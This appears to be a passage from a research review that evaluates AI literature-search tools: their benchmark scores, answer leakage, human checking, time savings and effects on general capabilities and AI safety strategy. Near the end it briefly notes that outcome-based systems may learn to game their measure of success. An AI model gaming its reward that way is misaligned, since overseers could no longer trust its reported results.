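| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| Kimi K3 (100 reviews) | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.228 | 0.389 | 0.248 |
| Average | 0.288 | 0.369 | 0.285 |

Open search raised the average score by 0.08, and blocking the reviews removed that gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from finding the finished answer, even though the models had instructions not to use Cochrane reviews. The filter also blocked some legitimate sources, which may explain part of the drop, but most of what it blocked revealed the answer.

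Most of the differences between no search and clean-room search are too small to interpret, because the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.037 or more. The models may also have known more without search than the dates suggest. Cochrane's updates to its reviews usually leave the conclusions unchanged, so a model could have learned those conclusions from an earlier edition in training.

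Specialised research agents also depended on the finished reviews. OpenAI's o3-deep-research fell from 0.508 with open search to 0.337 in the clean room, which was still the best clean-room score in the original test. DR Tulu, the small agent that did well on ScholarQA-CS2, came last with 0.145. It relied almost entirely on short passages from papers and hardly ever opened a page. Qwen3.5 9B, a general model of similar size, scored 0.248 with the same tools. DR Tulu may be overfitted to the tests it was trained for.

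### Better coverage, lower precision

Clean-room search helped the models cover more of the reviewers' conclusions. Across the seven models, average recall rose from 0.29 without search to 0.33 with it. But average precision fell from 0.41 to 0.34, so F1 scores barely changed.

Precision fell mainly because the answers contained more statements that the grader did not find in the review. For GPT-5.1, the share of such statements rose from 59% to 66%, while the share that contradicted the review rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%. Some of the added statements may be correct findings from individual studies. Others may appear in the full review, because the grader worked from summaries such as the review's abstract.

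GPT-5.1's clean-room answers contained an average of 53 facts, compared with about 11 in the reviewers' conclusions. The reviews supported 87% of the GPT-5.1 statements they addressed, so an F1 of 0.30 does not mean that 70% of the answer was wrong. But with so many statements per answer, even a low error rate left 81% of the clean-room answers contradicting the review at least once.

Some of the contradictions concerned a review's main finding. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review had found the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, based on evidence of low to very low certainty.

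To check the scoring, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers to 100 of the questions. These answers scored 0.95, so the grading process takes little off the score of a correct answer. A second expert team would presumably score lower because it would choose different details and wording, so 0.95 isn't a fair estimate of how well people would do.

### Newer models

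The SciConBench dashboard tracks new models each month on a fixed core set of questions and on newly published reviews, always in the clean room. In the September 2026 results, GPT-6.1 Sol had a clear lead. Six of the seven models tested on 185 recent reviews scored as follows:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.284 | 0.463 |
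| Kimi K3 | 0.323 | 0.329 | 0.402 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.321 | 0.295 | 0.430 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.264 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.372 |

The set of reviews differs from the earlier one, so the scores are not directly comparable. Kimi K3 scored 0.308 and 0.323 on the two sets, which suggests that the new set was not much easier.

All these models had the same search tools, so Sol's lead must come from how it searched, read and wrote. Its advantage was precision: it may have made fewer mistakes, kept closer to the question, or both. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had higher recall, meaning they covered more of the reviewers' conclusions. Opus 5.5 is a very strong model, yet its F1 was about the same as that of much cheaper ones.

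### Did the search or the model fail?

To find out where answers went wrong, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of the agents' work. In 18, the agent made mistakes when it combined the evidence. It turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, for example, or gave an effect size that appeared in none of its sources. Some of these agents had even retrieved the Cochrane review itself. In 6 logs, the agent made mistakes in finding or choosing sources, such as reading older studies instead of newer and better ones. (A log could contain both kinds of mistake.)

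With only 20 logs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 68% to 99% for mistakes in combining evidence and 12% to 54% for mistakes in finding or choosing it. The count may also miss some search failures, because a paper that an agent misreported appears in its log but a paper it never found does not. SciConBench does not score which of a review's studies an agent found.

One published example could be either kind of failure. o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain, and named two. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. o3-deep-research may have reported those two trials correctly and missed others that changed the overall result.

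A better way to test the model separately from search is to give it the studies, as in oracle retrieval. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The reference answer can also be that the effect is uncertain or that there is too little data. All 25 models tested relied too heavily on weak studies.

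For example, three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. No trial found a significant difference on its own, so a model answered that survival was the same. But the combined trials showed that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). The model had counted significant results instead of combining the data.

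In another case, one of two studies found that starting HIV treatment early raised the risk of an inflammatory reaction, and the other found no significant difference. The model answered that early treatment raised the risk. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases and because the reaction is hard to recognise and the people diagnosing it knew which treatment the patients had received.

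Better search would not have prevented either mistake, since the model already had the studies. A larger model might not have prevented them either, since Polzak and colleagues found that neither model size nor reasoning consistently improved accuracy. They also found that extra training on medical knowledge lowered accuracy. A program could have fixed the CPR answer by combining the numbers after a model extracted them.

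These results are limited because the models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, are now old and received only the abstract for about two thirds of the 329 articles. The researchers checked that the supplied texts contained enough numbers to answer the questions, but an abstract may not report who knew which treatment a patient had received.

Together, the two studies are good evidence that finding the right papers is not enough to reach the conclusions of expert reviews. They are weaker evidence that synthesis depends only on the model, because neither compared a good search system with a better one. Sol's score shows that a newer model can do better with the same search tools, but a larger or more expensive model does not always do better.

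### OpenEvidence and Google's AI answers

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three tools that people already use for health questions. OpenEvidence is a search tool for clinicians, AI Overview is the summary above Google's search results, and AI Mode is Google's conversational search. The researchers could not block these tools from accessing the Cochrane reviews.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers with at least one contradiction |
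|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence scored highest, but o3-deep-research with open search scored nearly the same (0.508), even though it was instructed not to use Cochrane reviews. OpenEvidence's answers contained almost 30 statements each, so although only 3.0% of its statements contradicted the review, half of the answers had at least one contradiction.

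This audit can't show whether the tools' errors came from search or synthesis. The paper attributes them to poor synthesis because the reviews were available online, but the tools may not have found the reviews or been able to read them in full. The audit does show that users can't rely on these tools to report an existing review correctly.

### When an expert review already exists

The clean room measures how well a tool can reach a conclusion for itself, but users usually don't care whether it does. When a doctor asks about a treatment, a tool that finds a current Cochrane review and reports it accurately has given a good answer. Blocking the review removes the best source, so the test doesn't show how useful the tool would be.

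Wang and colleagues' results raise the same issue. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search selected sources such as PubMed, returned no leaked answers to the medical exam questions, but it did for 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, which come from PubMed articles. This counts as leakage if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but a literature tool is supposed to find the article that answers a question.

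For questions with a current Cochrane review, a tool could give better answers without a better model by first searching for the review and then quoting its conclusions word for word, including the certainty ratings. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, compared with 0.52 for OpenEvidence. The tool would need good search, a current index and permission to use the text. The model would only have to judge whether the review answers the question, though it could get this wrong.

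This doesn't help when no review has answered the question, and the clean-room scores are a better guide in that case. An outdated review is an intermediate case. Cochrane recommends checking for new studies about every two years, and most updates leave the conclusions unchanged. So a tool that quotes the old review will usually be right, but it has to detect when a new trial changes the answer.

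## Do researchers do better work with these tools?

The tests so far scored what the tools produced, but a researcher can reword a poor query, correct a wrong answer or fail to notice it. Suppose a tool is right with probability $a$, and its user catches and corrects a share $c$ of its errors. If the user never spoils a correct answer, the share of final answers that are correct is

$$a+(1-a)\,c$$

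A more accurate tool can lead to slightly worse work if people check it less. For example, if a tool is right 90% of the time and its user catches 10% of its errors, 91% of the final answers are correct. If a tool is right 80% of the time but its user catches 60% of its errors, 92% are correct.

### Does a larger model help the people who use it?

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) kept the search system fixed and varied the model. They recruited people online and paid a bonus for correct answers to nine questions about a 406-page flight manual, such as what a pilot should do if a door opens in flight. Each of the 112 participants included in the results had the manual as a PDF and a chat assistant that ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion weights. For every message, the same embedding search gave the model the five closest of 2,497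 passages.

For comparison, the researchers entered each question unchanged into the assistant. They also asked the models without search, and the models mostly failed. Search improved the scores of all three models, and people working with the assistant did significantly better than the assistant alone at every model size. People with the 8B model did better than people with the 3B model, but people with the 70B model did not do significantly better than those with the 8B model (p = 0.35). Model size made more difference when the assistant worked alone.

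The participants' messages suggest how they made up for a smaller model. Most began by pasting in the question. When that failed, they split it into parts, added context, or gave the assistant a relevant excerpt from the manual. A search agent does some of this work itself, such as searching again when its first attempt fails, so a person may add less to it.

Participants also repeated the assistant's mistakes. They used it for 91% of their answers and relied on it alone for 66%. They did worst on a question about how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle, but turning around takes only half of one. Participants often reported the full-circle time even when the text in front of them mentioned 360 degrees.

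People using the assistant did better than the assistant alone, but the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant helped them, because no group worked with only the PDF. The people also had the whole manual and unlimited attempts, while the assistant alone had five passages and one attempt. With 37 or 38 people per model, the test could have missed a modest advantage for the 70B model. Because every participant used the same retriever, the results don't show how much a better one would have helped.

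Users' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. On a combined score for user experience, the 3B model got 7.0, the 8B model 4.4 and the 70B model 7.7. Only the difference between the 8B and 70B models was statistically significant, yet people using those two models answered about equally well.

### Data extraction in real reviews

The largest comparison with a human-only group concerns data extraction. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction by Claude, checked by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, within six systematic reviews that were already under way. The reviews used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Adjudicators judged the results without knowing which process had produced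 them.

| | Claude and a human checker | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Across all items, the process with Claude made about 190 fewer errors, but only about 20 fewer major ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed items were the most common error in both processes. They are hard to catch because the checker has to search the paper for something that isn't in the table.

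The 2-point difference in accuracy is also less certain than its narrow confidence intervals suggest. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but one confusingly written paper can cause many errors. The scoring also involved judgment, since the adjudicators must have accepted two different answers for at least 2.8% of the items. The two processes gave different answers for 22.8% of the items, but their error rates add up to only 20%.

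The process with Claude took a median of 41 minutes less per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. The saving came from having a model read the paper first, not from search, since both processes started from the papers.

Two smaller experiments also found that the tools saved time. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data from trials, half of the time with suggestions from LEADS, a model for medical literature. With LEADS, their accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, and the average time per task fell from 114 to 83 seconds. An earlier version of the paper reports that LEADS saved much more time on trial results than on study characteristics, which are often in the abstract. In the tests by Bianchi and colleagues, Elicit also left out the most details when extracting trial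 results, so these tools may save the most time on the data that most needs careful checking.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which five experienced reviewers in Japan summarised and assessed articles on mpox, with or without a summary by o3. Software recorded how long they took. The summaries saved an average of 7.9 minutes per article, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, so the trial could not detect any improvement in quality. The articles were in English and o3's summaries were in Japanese, the reviewers' native language, so some of the saving may have come from translation.

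A faster model would save little more time if people still had to check everything. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction by the model and review by people together took just under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. The model took 27 seconds of that, so an instant model would have cut the total by only about 3%. A more accurate model, or one that linked each value to its place in the paper, could save more time by making the checks quicker.

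*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a plan to compare the two processes on 100 trials using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The adjudicator will examine only items on which the processes disagree, so if both make the same mistake, it will go unnoticed.

### How much time does a whole review take?

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared all the stages of a review. In early 2024, two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, each reviewed how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They had the same instructions, but only one used AI tools.

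| Stage | AI tools used | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding papers | Elicit, Consensus | 23 | 16 | 7 |
| Selecting papers | Claude 2 | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Analysing papers | Claude 2 | 34 | 15 | 19 |
| Combining the findings | Claude 2, ChatGPT 4 | 32.5 | 18.5 | 14 |
| Revising the draft | – | 18.25 | 27 | −8.75 |
| Total | | 117.75 | 90.5 | 27.25 |

The hours spent at each stage suggest how much search and the models each contributed. The search tools saved 7 hours, or 11 excluding the 4 hours the researcher spent choosing tools. Reading and writing with general models saved 33 hours, but selection and revision took almost 13 hours longer. This division is only rough, because Elicit's summaries also come from a language model and helped the researcher judge papers while searching.

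Only one person used each method, so ordinary differences between the two researchers could explain much of the result. The government departments that received the reviews preferred the first draft written without AI, so the draft written with AI needed more revision. Egan and colleagues judged the final versions similar in quality. Of the 38 different papers in the two reviews, only four appeared in both. Two researchers without AI might also have chosen different papers on such a broad topic.

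Companies claim larger savings. Lau and Golder quote Elicit's claim that it speeds up systematic reviews by up to 80% and saves 16 hours per review. If 16 hours is 80% of the work, the whole job takes 20 hours. But Lau and Golder say a traditional systematic review takes 6 to 18 months, so those 20 hours can cover only a small part of one. *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*, which presents the review software AutoLit, reports savings of 50% to 80% on the most laborious stages.

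| Study or claim | Work covered | Time saved | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishikane and colleagues | Summarising and assessing an article | 23%, possibly none | Recorded by software |
| LEADS | Data extraction | 27% | Recorded by participants |
| Custom ChatGPT | Data extraction and checking | About 60% | Comparison with human extraction |
| Egan and colleagues | Whole rapid review | 23% | Hours logged by two researchers |
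| Elicit | Systematic review | Up to 80% | Company's claim |
| AutoLit | Most laborious stages | 50–80% | Paper presenting the tool |

Researchers' impressions are weaker evidence than any of these timings. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026), ten researchers used three kinds of tools on 19 evidence reports for the UK foreign ministry. Of their comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative. Of their comments on quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative. The team did not produce the same reports without AI, so the comments show that the tools felt fast but not how much time they saved.

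Time savings are also weak evidence that the finished review is better. According to *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), studies have mostly measured time and screening accuracy, and have neglected the quality of the final review and the time spent on checking.

### How much do people check?

Citations help only if readers open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students rarely opened the references, and the highest click rate for any chatbot was about 12%. They rarely hovered over them for a preview either, with rates below 25% for every chatbot. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for a chatbot with less accurate references. The questions were on general topics, such as why leaves change colour, and researchers may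 check more carefully when their work depends on the answer.

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of the 75 researchers who used AI (17.3%) admitted to citing papers it had suggested without reading them. Yet 41.3% of the 75 said they often or very often came across invented references.

Usage data from Asta suggest that many people read its reports quickly. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that the median session with its report tool lasted 8 minutes, including about 2 minutes of waiting for each report. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) tested the tool and found that reports averaged about 2,400 words and cited about 27 papers. The six minutes left after the wait for one report are hardly enough to read it, let alone check its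 sources. But users often return to a report later, and Haddad and colleagues found that they look at the cited evidence more as they gain experience.

Checking can also fail when people do it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some people who trusted a chatbot checked its answers by asking the same chatbot, which may repeat its mistake.

Careful users still have to read the papers, which limits how much time a tool can save them. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with people who use such evidence in their work. One said that AI had made writing PubMed queries much faster, but that reading the papers still took the most time. Another had stopped using AI to find papers after seeing too many invented sources. Several found summaries hard to verify without links to the exact passages.

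### What do researchers read and cite?

The largest study found evidence against the concern that researchers who rely on the same few tools might all end up reading the same famous papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 246 million views and downloads of preprints. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, readers who came from Bing opened books 26% more often than expected from the trend among Google users. They also opened slightly newer papers and papers with fewer citations.

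Kusumegi and colleagues used the wording of abstracts to identify authors who had started using language models. Compared with other authors, these adopters became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2% fewer citations. The researchers caution that they can't show the models caused these changes. Authors who adopt a new tool early may differ from others, and using a model to write an abstract doesn't mean using one to find papers. The data also end in mid-2024, before most current search agents existed.

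Tools may still favour papers that are free to read. The reading data can't show this because preprints are free to everyone. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that open-access papers are over-represented among the references models generate, and warns that research behind paywalls could become less visible. Adding search doesn't necessarily solve this, because Asta's full-text search, for example, covers only open-access papers and can find a paywalled paper only through its abstract.

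*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared several AI tools with a human review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The tools found most or all of the most important articles, but they reached some publishers' articles much more easily than others' and found recent work more often than older work. Users could not see these gaps from the output. The paper recommends giving the tools access to journal subscriptions and searching publishers' sites separately. Both remedies improve the search without changing the model.

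There is less sign that Asta sends everyone to the same papers. According to Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, a public dataset of its reports covers 113,000 queries and contains about 4 million citations to about 2 million publications. That is an average of two citations per publication, although Asta could still cite a small group of papers very often. The two researchers also asked Asta the same ten questions twice, four days apart, and the cited papers changed noticeably. The papers a researcher reads and cites may therefore depend partly on the day they ask.

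## Does adding retrieval leave general capabilities unchanged?

Some people who worry about the pace of AI progress hope that better search can make a language model more useful for research without advancing general capabilities such as reasoning, coding and planning. The claim that retrieval leaves these capabilities unchanged can mean that the model's weights stay the same, that the model and its search system together gain no general ability, or that building the tool does not speed up the development of general AI.

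If a tool adds search only when someone asks a question, the model's weights stay the same. Ai2's Scholar QA, for example, can send the passages it retrieves to a commercial model whose weights Ai2 can't access. Without the search, that model would answer as it did before. But the makers of some literature tools also train the model, as they did with OpenScholar-8B and DR Tulu, which changes its weights.

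### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis, its makers looked for questions that nobody could answer with a quick internet search. If search still raises the score, the gain may be more general.

Anthropic has tested several of its models on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a summary of the test, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the others come from Vellum, a software company that reported Anthropic's results.

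| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Opus 5 with tools scored higher than Fable 5.1 without them, so tools can make up for a somewhat weaker model on this exam. But search was only one of the tools. Mythos Preview could also run programs, which helps with calculations, and could work through up to 3 million tokens by periodically condensing its notes. The scores don't show how much each contributed.

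Some of the gain could also come from finding the exam's answers online. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if it had come from such a page. These precautions matter because the gains are small. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' study of medical questions, leaked answers raised scores by up to about 4 points.

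Tests such as HotpotQA and LABBench2 suggest that search mostly adds facts, but nobody has measured how much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from looked-up facts. On HotpotQA's fact-based questions, search raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score by 43 points. On LABBench2, tools raised the average score of five models by 19 points but did not help them explain why experts had rejected a study.

Whether extra facts count as a general ability depends on the definition. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes accuracy on typical tasks among general capabilities. By that definition, a system that answers more questions correctly in dozens of subjects has gained general ability, even if it looked up every additional answer. If general ability means reasoning well once the facts are known, there is little evidence of a gain. A higher exam score doesn't by itself show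 better reasoning, because benchmarks often measure abilities other than the ones they are meant to measure, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

The broader definition seems more useful for judging risks. Suppose a model can't use a new programming library until it reads the manual. Letting it search for the manual doesn't make the model a better programmer, but the system can write programs that it couldn't write before.

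### Training a model to search

Many search agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely. *Search-R1* (2025) used it to teach two models to alternate between reasoning and searching. On average, one model's results improved by 41% and the other's by 20% over ordinary retrieval methods. The training method extended one that DeepSeek had used to improve reasoning without search, so in this case research on general AI helped search. These results don't show whether learning to search also improves a model's other abilities.

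The most direct test comes from Tencent. Hongzhan Chen, Xiaoyu Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*, first trained the company's Hunyuan3 model only on search tasks. Its average reward on five of Tencent's own search tests rose from 0.42 to 0.64, but its scores fell on 15 of 18 general tests. In a second stage, the model continued to practise searching while also learning from four expert models, one each for mathematics, coding, logic and science. The model wrote its own answers to problems in these fields, and training moved its word choices closer to the expert's. These are the average changes from the original model, in percentage points:

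| General tests | After search training | After adding expert teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (2 tests) | −0.9 | +3.1 |
| Mathematics (8) | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| Science (4) | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Logical reasoning (4) | −2.4 | +4.7 |
| All 18 | −2.0 | +2.0 |

The later gains seem to have come from the teachers. When the researchers instead mixed search with general problems and used only reinforcement learning, the model scored an average of 2.1 points below the original. So learning to search did not improve this model's mathematics or logic, and probably made them slightly worse.

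Search training does seem to help with some other tasks that involve acting step by step. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7B model only on answering questions with search, then tested it in four unfamiliar environments:

| Environment | Before | After search training |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping on a website | 28.6 | 47.1 |
| Moving around a grid | 67.0 | 80.3 |
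| Crafting items in a game | 33.6 | 35.3 |
| Household tasks | 26.6 | 16.8 |

The average gain was 5.9 points, compared with 14.9 on the search task itself. The model may mainly have learned to take one action at a time and respond to the result. The most capable current models can already do this well and would probably gain less.

DR Tulu's average on three short-answer tests also rose, from 58.0% to 61.3%, after reinforcement learning on only long-answer questions. But Shao and colleagues let it search in all three tests, so the gain may reflect better searching rather than better general capabilities.

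These results may not hold for other models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematics training had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a Gemma model on many other tasks. The results may also depend on the tool. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method that trains agents to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter and helps them apply what they learn to other fields.

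Training methods may spread to other AI systems more easily than abilities do. Shao and colleagues' method of updating the grading criteria during training could work for many open-ended tasks besides literature reviews. They also released their data and code, including software for training agents on long tasks with many tool calls. A developer could use this software to train a general agent without DR Tulu itself. It seems plausible that search research speeds up general AI in this way, but nobody has measured by how much.

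### Retrieval in pretraining

Developers can also build retrieval into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The best-known example is DeepMind's RETRO, presented in 2021, which looked up similar passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens while it processed text. It performed about as well as GPT-3 on a broad collection of texts, with one twenty-fifth as many weights.

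RETRO is the clearest case of retrieval research that was also research on general capabilities, because it worked on text prediction, which is how language models acquire most of their abilities. Its influence on today's models is harder to establish. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, retrieval helped larger models less, so it may add little to the general capabilities of the largest ones.

### Money and data from users

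The operator of a literature tool that runs on a commercial model pays the model's developer for every question. In Ai2's tests, a Scholar QA report with GPT-5 cost $1.10, so a million reports would cost about $1.1 million. A million literature answers from DR Tulu would cost about $1,800, none of which has to go to a leading AI company because anyone can run the model.

Even $1.1 million is a tiny share of the billions of dollars that a leading AI company earns in a year, so the payments are probably too small to noticeably affect how fast these companies develop new models. The payments could grow as tools move to agents, which often use far more computation per question. Toolmakers have more reason to switch to agents now that plain agents with the newest models can outscore some specialised pipelines.

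The questions people ask are also useful as training data. Shao and colleagues used about 5,000 questions from users of OpenScholar and of SearchArena, a site for comparing search tools, to train DR Tulu by reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence that usage data can improve a model, but DR Tulu was small and specialised in research. Whether a large developer can train on the questions a toolmaker sends depends on their contract.

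### Faster AI research

AI developers read papers too, so a better literature tool may help them build stronger models. No study has measured this effect, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose a developer spends 10% of their time on literature and a tool saves a quarter of that, close to the 23% saved in the whole-review comparison by Egan and colleagues. The developer then finishes the same work in 97.5% of the time and is 2.6% faster. Even a tool that eliminated all time spent on literature would make them only 11% faster.

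The effect could be much larger if the tool also designs experiments or writes code, but those abilities come mostly from the language model. Anthropic has treated the model itself as a concern. Its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), states that recent models can accelerate their own development. Anthropic had therefore limited how much Claude would help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The card's changelog shows that Anthropic updated its account of these safeguards two days after publication (Anthropic, 2026).

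### Changing the order of progress

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against danger. People can rarely stop a technology, but they may be able to influence which technologies arrive first. Better research tools could count as protective if they help people understand risks in time.

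Hendrycks and Mazeika apply a similar idea to AI safety research. They warn of "capabilities externalities", which occur when work meant to improve safety also makes models more capable in general. Greater capability can make a model safer or more dangerous, so they recommend measuring both effects and preferring methods that improve safety alone. In their view, teaching a model to be honest is a better safety project than making it more accurate, because accuracy is a general capability.

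Hendrycks and Mazeika are cautious about tools that improve reasoning. They tentatively list machine learning for better political decisions as a possible area of safety research, because it could have hard-to-avoid side effects on capabilities. For AI systems that do moral philosophy, they advise using existing capabilities and not advancing general abilities to do research or find the truth. Adding an index to an existing model fits this advice better than training a stronger research agent does. But their checklist of possible capability side effects includes "researching" and "models accessing the Internet", so they would probably have concerns about either project.

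One objection is that safety researchers sometimes need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems don't require them, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. The second point also weakens the case against literature tools, because if so many others are already working on general capabilities, one more search tool will make little difference to their progress.

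### The case for Elicit

In 2022, Ought, the non-profit lab that created Elicit, explained why it was building the tool. It expected AI to become more capable anyway, and wanted more of that capability to go to research, forecasting and planning than to persuasion or military robots. It also hoped Elicit would demonstrate a safer way to build AI, using "process-based" systems that break a task into steps people can understand and supervise, such as searching, summarising and classifying. An "outcome-based" system learns whatever produces good final results, so it may learn to game the measure of success.

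Some newer research agents depart from this design. Elicit's Research Agent makes its own plan, and DR Tulu learned mainly from rewards for its final answers. People can still read the agents' steps, but they no longer lay them out in advance.

A reader asked Ought whether Elicit might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on AI safety. Ought replied that if Elicit turned out to be very useful for capabilities research, it would also be very useful for safety research. Whether this is reassuring depends on which field gains more. Let $S$ be the amount of safety research completed by the time AI reaches some dangerous level. If a tool speeds up safety research by a share $g_s$ and capabilities research by $g_c$, then

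$$S_{\text{new}}=S\cdot\frac{1+g_s}{1+g_c}$$

If safety and capabilities research both become 10% faster, $S$ stays the same. But the dangerous level arrives about 9% sooner, which leaves less time for things a literature tool does little to speed up, such as passing laws. $S$ increases only if the tool speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose safety researchers spend 30% of their time on literature and AI developers spend 10%. A tool that saves a quarter of this time makes safety research 8.1% faster and capabilities research 2.6% faster, so $S$ rises by about 5%. If the shares were swapped, $S$ would fall by about 5%.

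Ought planned to favour safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". It also noted that, as a non-profit, it did not need its product to succeed commercially. Elicit has since become commercially successful, and a company that sells subscriptions is less free to choose its users by their effect on AI risk.

The reader also doubted that better reasoning would make powerful organisations more careful, since few of them prepare well even for predictable dangers such as pandemics. Ought said it would monitor how people used Elicit and change its plans if the costs outweighed the benefits. However, Ought's long-term goal makes such effects harder to contain, because it wanted Elicit to help with any task that involves evidence, arguments, plans or decisions, including AI development.

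Others were more concerned about Elicit's suppliers than its users, because tools like it add to demand for frontier models. But some people who worried about AI saw such customers as a good influence. An essay on AI persuasion, quoted in *My notes for managees at Ought*, recommends that people "support API customers like Ought", meaning organisations that pay to use an AI company's model in their own products. Demand from these customers might encourage the company to make its models more truthful. It is unclear which effect is larger, but a small customer probably has little influence either way.

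### Speeding up tools for reasoning

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues for a much larger effort to build AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and safety research. It suggests that about 30% of the people who work on existential risk should focus on this. It also argues that a lead of a few months could be enough if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

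Several of its proposed methods, such as building better interfaces and adding software around a model, leave the general model unchanged. Others, including collecting training data and creating benchmarks, can lead to better models. Anthropic has built benchmarks for conceptual reasoning, the ability to assess arguments on questions whose answers nobody can easily check. One contains expert-rated arguments on topics such as philosophy and risks from advanced AI. A model that did better on these benchmarks might help safety researchers and be better at judging studies, where literature tools are still weak. But it would also be better at reasoning in general, so the externalities that Hendrycks and Mazeika warn about would be hard to avoid.

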